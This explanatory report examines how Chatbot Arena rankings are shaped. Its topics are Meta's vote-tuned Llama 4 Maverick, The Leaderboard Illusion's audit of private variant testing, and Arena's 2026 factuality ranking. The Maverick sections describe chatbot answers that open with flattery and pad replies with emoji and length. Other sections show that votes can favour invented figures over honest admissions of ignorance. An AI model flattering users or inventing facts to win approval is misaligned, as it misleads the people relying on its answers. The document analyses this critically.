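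Kireyev notes that his method would also work for hedging. Researchers could look for cases where the same model hedged its answer to a question on one occasion but not on another, and compare the votes. They would also need to check the facts. If one chatbot says the Thirty Years' War probably ended in 1648 and the other says flatly that it ended in 1648, a voter loses nothing by choosing the second answer, but the same preference does harm if the second answer gives the wrong year, such as 1658.

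## Llama 4 Maverick: a chatbot version tuned for the vote

Chatbots on Arena usually differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains the votes. In April 2025 Meta unintentionally provided something close to a before-and-after comparison when it entered one version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, in Arena's battles and released another to the public. The version in the battles ranked second, and the public version ranked 32nd.

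### One week in April

Meta released Maverick on Saturday, 5 April, as open weights, so anyone could download and run the trained model. Simon Willison's *llama 4*, a page on his software blog, reproduces the launch announcement, in which Meta advertised an "experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417. Meta added in fine print that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch first reported this, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

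On 7 April, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that several testers had found large differences between Maverick's performance on Arena and elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services still adjusting their installations, which he expected to take several days. That may explain some of the poor results, but the version on Arena was also a different model from the released one.

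By 8 April, Arena had responded in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the version's battles, with their prompts, answers and votes, in a viewer on LMArena's Hugging Face page. The page already had a viewer for GPT-4o-mini, whose high rank had surprised people in 2024. Arena also promised to rank the public version of Maverick and update its policy.

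The public version was on the leaderboard by 11 April. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post from that day showing it in 32nd place. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The Decoder gave the same rank on 12 April, but warned that score differences between models were often marginal. The drop of 30 places is therefore a poor guide to how often voters would have preferred the experimental version to the public one.

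### Meta's account of the version

A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the experimental version was "chat optimized" and "also performs well" on Arena, AI News reported. The word "also" makes the score sound like a side effect. In remarks that Willison quoted on 1 May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more bluntly that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He was criticizing Arena, which he thought tested things that ordinary people don't do in Meta's products.

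Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, the practice went beyond Arena.

These statements don't explain how Meta tuned the model or whether it used Arena's votes. Meta probably had access to some votes, because under the policy that LMSYS (2024) published, a company that tested an unreleased model received the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Researchers counted as many as 27 private Meta models on Arena in one month before the launch, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* (2025).

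### Long, cheerful answers

Arena released the 2,000 battles before the public version was on the site, so the battles show the experimental version against other companies' models. The Decoder described its answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter complained of 1,000-word replies to simple questions, pointless numbered lists, a tiresome "wacky" persona and lame jokes, and claimed that almost every answer opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!"

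These are one person's impressions, unsupported by counts, but they fit Arena's finding that the version lost rank after adjustments for formatting, tone and emoji. The opening praise may also work better on Arena than in daily use. The average voter casts only a few votes, so few are likely to have seen the same model often. Someone told once that their question is insightful may take it as a judgment of the question, but by the tenth time they know the chatbot says it to everyone. Goedecke similarly argues that people trying to get work done will choose the model that helps them finish fastest, whatever they preferred when judging isolated answers.

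In an example from Surge AI, the experimental version was asked "what time is it?" and produced bulleted options, bold text and emoji instead of answering. A chatbot without access to a clock can't know the time, so the accurate reply is one sentence admitting this. But Pasch found that such refusals rarely win votes, which gives a developer a reason to surround the admission with something livelier. Surge AI did not present the exchange as a battle, so it doesn't show how anyone voted.

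TBPN Digest's *Meta's Llama 4 launch sparks open source debate* (2025), a summary of a technology podcast, describes a vote in which a user had asked about the video game Fortnite. Claude gave a short, correct answer and the experimental Maverick gave a long, inaccurate one with emojis, but Maverick won. The example relies on the podcast's judgment of which answer was correct, and a single battle can't show how common such votes were.

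The newsletter reader also guessed that long answers help to hide mistakes. Users would notice "4+4=9" in the first line, but might miss it in a wall of text. This would change the trade-off in the previous section between *b*, the gain from a false claim that voters miss, and *c*, the loss from one they notice. Let *c* again be three times *b*, and say that voters notice an error 40% of the time in a short answer and 15% of the time in a long one:

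$$\text{short: } 0.60\,b - 0.40 \times 3b = -0.60\,b \qquad \text{long: } 0.85\,b - 0.15 \times 3b = +0.40\,b$$

The same false claim would lose votes in the short answer but gain votes in the long one. The detection rates here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for Maverick's battles.

### Was the tuned version less accurate?

No published measurement shows that the experimental version was less accurate than the public one. TBPN Digest contrasted the score of 1417 with Llama 4's poor results on independent tests, but outside testers were generally running the public version. The Decoder reported that this version beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an index of seven standard tests. On questions about long stories, however, its accuracy was 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results may show that Meta's advertising was misleading, but they can't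 show how the tuning affected accuracy.

Counting the wrong answers in the published battles would not settle the question either. Suppose each claim a chatbot makes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 25 claims has a 72% chance. The long answers would look much worse to a critic searching for mistakes, even though the same share of their claims is true. Whether that share or the total number of errors matters more depends on what the reader does with the answer.

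Researchers could use the published battles for a better test by giving the public version the same prompts and checking every claim in both sets of answers. If a fifth of the 2,000 prompts ask for facts, the test would have about 400 questions. With errors in 20% to 25% of answers, the difference between the versions would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The test could detect a ten-point decline in accuracy, but not one of two or three points.

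### How much of the rise was style?

When The Decoder switched on style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, and its score fell from 1417 to 1307. Style control re-estimates every other model's score too, so the 110-point drop doesn't measure the effect of formatting. The change in rank is more informative, and it was small. If length and markdown had produced the whole advantage over the public version, style control should have moved the experimental version much further down.

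Style control may have corrected too little for answers as long as Maverick's. On LMSYS's proportional measure of length, an answer five times as long as its rival scores 0.67, and one ten times as long scores only 0.82. If voters kept rewarding extra length beyond that point, some of the reward would have been counted as the model's strength. Style control also did not adjust for emoji, enthusiasm or praise.

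But the tuning may also have improved the answers' content, for example by making them more complete or better suited to the request. Installation problems may also have made the public version perform worse in its first days. The episode is good evidence that tuning a model for conversation can lift it from the middle of the ranking to near the top. The most visible change was in style, which probably explains a large part of the difference, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

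### Which complaint disclosure answers

In its April statement, Arena treated the problem as a lack of disclosure. 404 Media reported that Arena also defended the votes later that month, in reply to wider criticism. Arena said that preferences are subjective, "but that's exactly why they matter", and that if testing and data help models to suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

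Arena's *Our Response* goes further, saying that any sizeable gain in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". This was a reply to the claim that developers could gain a lot by testing many versions and picking a lucky one. As a general statement, though, it is hard to apply to Maverick. The experimental version was an improvement by definition if the word means whatever voters prefer, but the score can't show whether it was one if an improvement must also make the answers more reliable.

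Disclosure does address the complaint of a developer who chose Maverick for its score of 1417 and then downloaded a different version from the one voters had rated. Even here, Arena puts too much of the blame on Meta. Meta called the version experimental in its announcement and mentioned the tuning in the fine print. A 2024 Arena rule also limited the leaderboard to models that third parties could use. If outsiders could not get the experimental version, a clearer label would not have made it eligible.

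In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) called the statement a "pseudo-apology". He wanted a note beside the top model saying how many variants its maker had tested and how they scored. By then Arena was telling critics that it published scores only for publicly released models, which is hard to reconcile with what it had done three weeks earlier.

The rules became stricter. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena again limited the leaderboard to generally available models and promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from July. Under the policy of 30 April 2026, a company that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, as they did in Meta's case, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

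None of this would have changed the Fortnite vote, because voters choose blind and a label can't influence them. If Meta had released the experimental version to everyone and fully described its tuning, it would have completely answered the disclosure complaint, and the same answers would still have won the same votes. The rule that both versions must match could even encourage companies to release the vote-tuned version to the public, since that is now how they keep the score.

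A company can also change its model's style without breaking that rule. Arena's 2026 policy lets the provider of a public model choose the system prompt for its tests, and an instruction to be warm and thorough and to use plenty of emoji does not change the weights.

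## The Leaderboard Illusion: private testing and selection for voter taste

Meta had many chances to find a version of Llama 4 that Arena's voters liked. At the end of April 2025, about three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that 27 unreleased Meta models had appeared in Arena's battles before the launch. The researchers could not see how the 27 had scored, so it is unknown whether the Maverick that ranked second was the highest-scoring of them.

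The count was part of a wider audit that drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers argued that Arena had distorted the ranking by giving a few large companies more attempts, more battles and more data than everyone else.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, a company whose chatbots compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and wrote that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their model Aya Expanse to voters less often than its commercial rivals. Another author worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that the study cites as an example of low exposure. These interests are a reason to read the interpretation carefully, but outsiders can check many of the counts against Arena's public records.

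### Counting the unreleased models

Arena omits unreleased models from its published data. To find them, Singh and colleagues wrote a program that took part in 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and prompted the models for their identities. The reply from a model codenamed "anonymous-test", for example, identified it as Grok, built by xAI. The program then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so the program's votes should not have affected the scores.

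Chatbots sometimes name the wrong maker, and several of Arena's own experimental models said they were ChatGPT. The researchers therefore looked for consistent answers, published the codenames and invited corrections. They could not identify 14 of the models.

| Organisation | Unreleased text models identified | Largest share of one day's battles for a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% |
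| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| Cohere | 4 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 16.2% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 0 | 3.4% |

Meta had another 16 unreleased models on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Cohere's four models were part of the study. The researchers wrote that Meta tested all 27 text models in March, but their own records show that at least two of them, "frost" and "anonymous-engine-2", were in battles in February.

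The shares in the last column come from samples of 100 to 179 battles a day, and each is the highest of many measurements. Companies with many models had more chances to record a high figure, so they look more favoured than they were. Google had about 25 models in the sample and the Allen Institute had three, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

A company that runs its own models sees every prompt they receive, so more battles also give it more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences had received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

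The researchers also found that Arena had stopped showing most older models. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost no battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Counting both listed and unlisted retirements, Arena had retired 80% of commercial models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a smaller gap than in their shares of the data.

Retiring models can distort scores because a retired model's score depends only on the prompts users sent before it was retired. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have gained little from the change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The effect on Arena is probably smaller, because the simulated models had extreme strengths and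 weaknesses (one beat a particular rival 10% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second).

### The best of 27

When a company tests several variants and releases the best, part of the winner's lead may be luck. Between evenly matched models, the typical error in an Arena score depends on the number of decisive votes *n*:

$$\text{typical error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,200 votes, this is about 10 points. Suppose that a company tests 27 equally good variants with 1,200 votes each. Their measured scores will vary by a standard deviation of 10 points, and the highest of 27 such scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. The company will therefore publish a score about 20 points too high, enough to turn an even match into an apparent 52.9% win rate. (Singh and colleagues use an approximation, √(2 ln 27), which gives 2.6 standard deviations and is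 too high for so few variants.)

New votes correct this error because they weren't used to choose the winning variant. If Arena adds 3,600 new votes to the original 1,200, the original votes make up a quarter of the total and the expected excess falls from 20 points to 5. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected excess falls to zero.

In practice, variants of a model are rarely equal. One may write longer answers and another may be better at code, so voters may really prefer some to others. Say that their true scores vary by a standard deviation of 20 points, in addition to the 10 points of measurement error. The total spread is then √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of 27 variants comes out about 45 points above the average. The share of this lead that is real equals the real share of the variance, which is 400/500:

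| | Equal variants | Variants that really differ |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the best variant in testing | 20 points | 45 points |
| Part due to luck | 20 points | 9 points |
| Part that fresh votes will confirm | 0 points | 36 points |

(The parts are rounded.) The 36 points remain however many people vote after the release, because voters do prefer this variant to the average one.

Singh and colleagues count this lasting gain as part of the selection bias. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena treats it as real improvement and calls it "a good thing" that Arena helps companies find their best models. The score accurately measures how much voters like the released model, as Arena argues, but the researchers are right that it gives an unfair comparison of two companies if one had 27 attempts and the other had one. Whether the released model is better in any other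 sense depends on why voters preferred it.

The researchers also tested the effect on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, and the objection is sound. With margins of about 21 points on each score, identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time.

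Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably differed in how well they pleased voters. But the researchers describe these scores as the extremes of what they saw, so a typical pair of variants may be closer.

### Training on Arena's battles

A company can also train on the data it collects. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Arena data made up none of the first copy's training examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest were Cohere's own examples, which covered following instructions, mathematics, code and work in several languages. All three copies trained for the same 1,300 steps, with 128 examples per step.

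They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team had selected from users' requests. Each copy's answers competed against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the winners. The researchers then gave the copies MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects:

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
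|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. If GPT-4o's choices matched those of voters, this would correspond to a gain of about 204 points in Arena score. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, but not steadily as the share of Arena data grew, so the results are better evidence that the training added no knowledge than that it removed any.

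LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with no human votes, so the 112% figure doesn't measure gains on Arena itself. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings correlated 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation describes models in general, and a model trained on Arena data could improve more in GPT-4o's judgments than in people's votes. The gain on the real leaderboard is therefore unknown, but training that helped this much on Arena's own prompts would probably raise a model's score there at least a little.

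The experiment doesn't show what the model learned. It may have learned which kinds of answer people like, or it may have become better at the kinds of request they make. If the training answers were taken from the battles, many came from stronger chatbots, and imitating those answers would also help. Training a fourth copy on Arena's prompts with answers that had lost their battles would have helped separate these explanations.

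Separate evidence suggests that the prompts are worth learning. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the set by about a fifth in an average month. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. They also cite an analysis of 33,000 earlier Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

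This repetition could make a model's factual answers better or worse. A developer who knows that people keep asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry" can make sure the model gets it right, but this doesn't improve the model's ability to count letters. If people keep asking whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and voters usually prefer the myth, a model trained on the winning answers may learn to repeat it.

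MMLU can't detect this kind of harm because it tests whether a model can pick the correct option from a short list. On Arena, a chatbot has to decide what to assert and whether to admit that it doesn't know. A model could keep its MMLU score while learning to add invented details to its longer answers. Developers can also train on votes by building reward models from them instead of copying examples. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that the company built such models for a new kind of ranking in July 2026.

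### Arena's other objections

LMArena disputed several more of the study's claims. The first was about open models' share of the data, which LMArena put at 40.9% and the study's original version put at 8.8%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. The revised version of May 2025 lists open models both with and without such restrictions. Together they make up 38.6% of the data, so little of this disagreement remains.

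LMArena's second objection was to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by more than 100 points. It said this figure depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. The researchers' revised simulation gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box in the same version still gives 100 points from ten variants.

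Both sides' figures depend on how much the variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible but unproven. Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 or so that luck alone would produce by the method above, so it leaves out the lasting gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer.

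LMArena denied favouritism, saying that any company could test as many variants as the system had room for and that large laboratories tested more because they built more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Sara Hooker, the study's senior author and then head of Cohere's research division, told TechCrunch (as quoted by Slashdot) that only "a handful" of companies had learned from Arena that private testing was available. Her team said Cohere itself found out in November 2024, when it complained about how rarely its model appeared.

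Arena also disputed that its policy was unstated, noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, so the public rules evidently hadn't made this clear.

The last point concerned how unevenly battles were shared among models. Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the ranking, but Singh and colleagues saw no sign that Arena did so. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. This is sensible for a popular website, but it also gives the companies already at the top more data to help them stay there.

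Willison was disappointed by Arena's defence that it publishes scores only for released models. A company that releases only its highest-scoring variant follows that rule, and Arena then publishes only that variant's score.

The variants' scores that he wanted Arena to publish would help readers tell whether a company had a strong family of models or had adjusted one until it suited "the taste of the voters in the arena". Statisticians could also use them to estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. With 27 variants and 1,200 votes for each, luck could explain nearly all of the lead if the scores differed by no more than about 10 points, but most of it would be real if they differed by much more.

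Willison also passed on a suggestion from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to look at which models developers use through OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between them. These developers pay for the models and have to deal with the results of a bad choice, so they have more reason than Arena's voters to notice errors. But they also care about price, and Willison warned that a single large customer could change the ranking.

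Hooker did not soften her criticism after Arena replied, telling BetaKit that the leaderboard had "shown a clear pattern of unreliability in rankings". Singh and colleagues repeated all the main findings, including the gains on Arena-Hard, in their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Private testing in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' proposals. Since June 2025 it has kept a public list of retired models. In its first reply it promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models at once. A company with ten equal variants could have gained about 12 points by luck without receiving the label. Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has no ten-model threshold. Arena now calls the score of any model it tested anonymously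 before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, but the policy doesn't specify how many are enough or whether the old votes still count afterwards.

A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. The table compares the study's main recommendations with this policy:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares results for unreleased variants privately |
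| Don't let companies withdraw a variant's score | Companies can withdraw unreleased variants, but not public models |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for users' experience and the integrity of the ranking |
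| List retired models | Public list |

AI companies still test many variants privately in 2026, and Arena promotes the practice. Arena says in its FAQ that companies "test many variations to find the best one", and presents itself as a way for the public to influence the choice. It also still gives companies conversation data from these tests.

Arena has been less consistent about publishing its votes. In 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the ranking, but in its later policy the company commits only to releasing "portions" of its data periodically.

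### What selection does to accuracy

Singh and colleagues studied fairness and overfitting (doing well on one test without improving in general). They did not check whether voters prefer true answers. Their results would be the same if every voter were a careful fact-checker, in which case testing 27 variants on Arena would be a good way to find the most accurate one.

The effect on accuracy depends on how closely accuracy and appeal to voters go together among a company's variants. If *ρ* is the correlation between them and *s* is the standard deviation of the variants' accuracy, the expected change from choosing the best of 27, with the same spreads as in the earlier example, is:

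$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx 1.8 \times \rho \times s$$

Suppose the variants' accuracy differs by a standard deviation of two percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.5, the chosen variant is on average 1.8 points more accurate than a random one. If *ρ* is −0.5, it is on average 1.8 points less accurate, and if *ρ* is zero, selection doesn't change average accuracy. The study provides evidence that companies select among variants, but no evidence about *ρ*.

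Research on voters gives some reason to doubt that the correlation is strong. On Arena's search tab, Miroyan and colleagues found large differences in win rate between models that were almost equally accurate on short factual questions. Variants of one model are probably also close in accuracy, so tone and length could easily decide the winner. Pasch found that answers that admit to lacking information tend to lose, which suggests a negative correlation in that respect.

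In the first section's example, a chatbot version that invents figures scored 21 points higher than one that admits it doesn't know, because voters liked the invented figures. A developer who tests both with 1,200 votes each and releases the higher scorer has about a 93% chance of releasing the version that invents figures.

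## Arena's own fact-check of two million claims

A developer can't tell from votes alone which version of a chatbot makes up figures, so someone has to check them. On 14 July 2026 Arena began checking claims itself and added a ranking that combines votes with an estimate of how often each model's claims are true. Arena conceded in its announcement, *Factuality in the Arena*, that factuality "may not always be reflected in human preference votes", because checking claims by hand is slow.

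According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors to the text or search leaderboard see the new ranking only if they open the filters and choose "Factuality" under "Corrections". Arena's changelog lists no change to this up to 26 October 2026, so people who leave the filters alone still see a ranking that isn't adjusted for the fact-check.

### From an answer to a percentage

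Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps the claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. In Arena's examples, "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, although it is false (Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026). A claim that the president is doing a good job and a description of an invented boy in a story do not qualify.

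Several AI systems with web search then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena counts a claim as true if it agrees with verifiable information from credible online sources. It calibrates the estimates against claims that already have verified labels. If the calibration works, about 80 of every 100 claims rated at 80% are true.

Each answer gets the average probability of its claims, written *p̄* below. Arena converts the gap between the two averages into a result *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 is a clear win for answer A:

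$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B)/T}}$$

The constant *T* sets how much a small gap counts. Arena chose it so that these results vary as much as the votes do, but does not give its value. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a third of votes were ties, each counted as half a win, *T* would have to be about 3.3 points. An answer that leads by two points would then get about 65% of a win.

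### What an average leaves out

A higher average doesn't mean fewer errors. Here answer A wins on factuality, although a reader should expect more than three times as many false claims in it:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 5 |
| Average probability of being true | 90% | 88% |
| Expected number of false claims | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Chance of no false claims, if errors are independent | 12% | 53% |

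Arena argues that only someone facing extremely high stakes would choose a reply that says very little but is entirely true over a long, helpful one that is 90% true. This is reasonable for a request for a broad overview. But someone who asks for one date, or who plans to copy every figure into a report, may well prefer the short reply even when the stakes aren't extreme.

The average also gives every claim the same weight. If a user asks when the Thirty Years' War ended, an answer that gives the wrong year, 1658, and adds four correct background facts is 80% true. Five more correct background facts raise it to 90%. A developer could therefore improve a factuality score by padding answers with things that are easy to get right.

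Longer answers can also put a model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models' claims are each true 87% of the time, but one model makes five claims per answer and the other makes 20. If the checkers simply marked each claim true or false, and the answer with the higher share of true claims won, the model with shorter answers would get about 55% of the wins, counting ties as half, because short answers are more often free of errors.

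### Adding the facts to the votes

Arena fits one set of strengths, ξ, to the votes and the factuality results together. It looks for the strengths that make this combined loss as small as possible:

$$L(\xi) = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\xi) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\xi) + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i^2$$

Both main terms use the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A battle adds a large amount to the loss if its result was improbable given the strengths. In the votes term, the result is the user's choice, and in the facts term it is *s*. The weight *w* is 0.25 on the public leaderboard, and visitors can't change it. The last term is a small penalty that keeps the strengths from becoming extreme.

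With only two models, and ignoring that penalty, the fitted win rate is a weighted average:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = 0.75 \times \text{A's share of the votes} + 0.25 \times \text{A's average factuality result}$$

If model A wins 60% of the votes but averages 45% on factuality, its combined win rate is 56.25%, which shrinks its lead from 70 rating points to 44.

Arena says that at this weight, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". By the two-model formula, this is plausible for close competitors but would fail for a model that voters liked far more than its rivals. A model that leads by 10 points on votes falls behind if its average factuality result is below about 46%. A model with a 100-point lead falls behind only if that result is below 8%, and one that wins more than two-thirds of the votes stays in front whatever its factuality result.

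### Answers that make no claims

An answer may contain nothing to check, perhaps because the chatbot declined to answer or because the user asked for a poem. Arena distinguishes four cases, shown here with examples about the Thirty Years' War:

| Checkable claims | Factuality result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In both answers | Depends on the gap between the averages | One answer gives 1648, the other 1658 |
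| In one answer, true on the whole | Tie | One gives 1648, the other admits it doesn't know |
| In one answer, false on the whole | Loss for the answer with the claims | One gives 1658, the other admits it doesn't know |
| In neither answer | None; only the vote counts | Two poems about the war |

A chatbot that stays silent can therefore never lose on factuality. Arena relies on the votes to discourage chatbots from saying nothing at all.

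Arena doesn't define "on the whole". If it means an average above 50%, an answer with six true claims and four false ones ties with an honest "I don't know".

Even when the other chatbot's claims are false, the reward for honesty may be too small. In Pasch's older data, technical refusals (such as a chatbot replying that it has no access to live data) won about 26% of decisive votes. If voters treat refusals the same way when the other chatbot is making things up, a refusal's combined result is 0.75 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 1, or about 44%, rising to about 51% if tied votes count as half a win. At a weight of 25%, admitting ignorance therefore does roughly as well as outright fabrication. Against an answer that is true on the whole, a refusal gets between 32% and 39%, which is fair if the answer is accurate but less so if four of its ten claims are false.

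### What the checkers found

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

On these figures, an average text answer contains about 0.65 false claims and an average search answer about one. The models with web search were slightly more accurate per claim but made nearly twice as many claims. Arena automatically sends prompts to the search side when they seem to need the web, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether searching helps.

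Arena calls the 87% only a "marginal true claim rate", which could mean the share of claims with a probability above one half or the average probability. The two can differ noticeably. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave 12,681 chatbot claims a truth score from 0 to 100. The average score was 90.3, but 95.7% of the claims scored above 50. More than half of the remaining claims scored exactly 50, so the share judged true also depends partly on how undecided claims are counted.

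Arena found the models most accurate on mathematics, reasonably accurate on software, medicine and science, and least accurate on law and government, though it describes the differences as slight. On the French site Compar:IA, bold text was most strongly associated with winning votes when the subject was politics or law. If both results hold up and Arena's voters behave the same way, they rely on presentation most in the subjects where the models are least accurate.

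Raising the weight on factuality lowers the scores of most of the models that voters like best. The pattern varies by company:

| Company | Change in score as the factuality weight rises | Trend in factuality across releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rises or holds | Steady improvement |
| xAI | Rises or holds | Uneven, improving recently |
| Anthropic | Falls or holds | Roughly level over the past year |
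| Google | Falls or holds | The older Gemini 2.5 models remain the most factual |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement from Muse Spark to 1.1, but still behind |

The score of Baidu's Ernie 5.1 also falls sharply. Most open models' scores fall too, by varying amounts, except those of Mistral Medium 3.5 and a Tencent model. xAI's record is uneven and includes a large drop in factuality with Grok 4.1.

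These changes affect models near the top of the default ranking. LNT's *The World’s Best AI Models Have a New King* (2026) reported that in July Anthropic held the first five places and Meta's Muse Spark models the next two, ahead of Google and OpenAI. A visitor who used that order to judge factual reliability would have put Meta ahead of OpenAI, but Arena's own checkers found the opposite.

The falling scores do not show that winning votes makes a model less factual. When two measures are only weakly related, whatever ranks first on one tends to be closer to average on the other. If the correlation between votes and factuality were 0.2, a model two standard deviations above average on votes would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on factuality. Its score would fall as weight shifted from votes to factuality, even though more popular models still tended to be slightly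 more accurate. Models at the bottom of the vote ranking would tend to rise for the same reason.

### What a weak correlation says about single votes

Arena reports a "weak positive correlation" between models' preference scores and their factuality scores but gives no coefficient. It calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that neither is much help in predicting the other. This is direct evidence against using the vote ranking to find the most factual model. It is much weaker evidence about how people vote when one answer is true and the other false, because the correlation compares models' averages, and two models can have the same average for very different reasons.

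Suppose models A and B meet in 100 battles. In five of them only A is right, in another five only B is right, and voters choose the correct answer all ten times. In the other 90 battles the answers are equally accurate, and voters choose A's more readable answer 60% of the time. A wins 59 battles in all, although the models are equally factual. The vote scores therefore don't measure the models' accuracy, even though voters never chose a less accurate answer.

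Conversely, votes can correlate strongly with factuality across models even when voters ignore accuracy. Suppose a company's newest models are both more accurate and better written than its old ones, and voters judge only the writing. The newest models would get more votes and also score higher on factuality. But when an old model was right and a new one wrong, most voters would still choose the new one.

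Errors by the checkers would also weaken the correlation, especially if most models are about equally accurate, because modest noise can hide a real relationship when true differences are small. Miroyan and colleagues found only a four-point range in accuracy among the search models they tested on short questions.

Arena's announcement doesn't say how often the less factual answer wins the vote, which would settle the matter. Arena could calculate this, because it has votes on the battles it sampled and has scored the claims in both answers. It could count the battles in which one answer was clearly more accurate and report how often voters chose the other, separately for answers of similar length.

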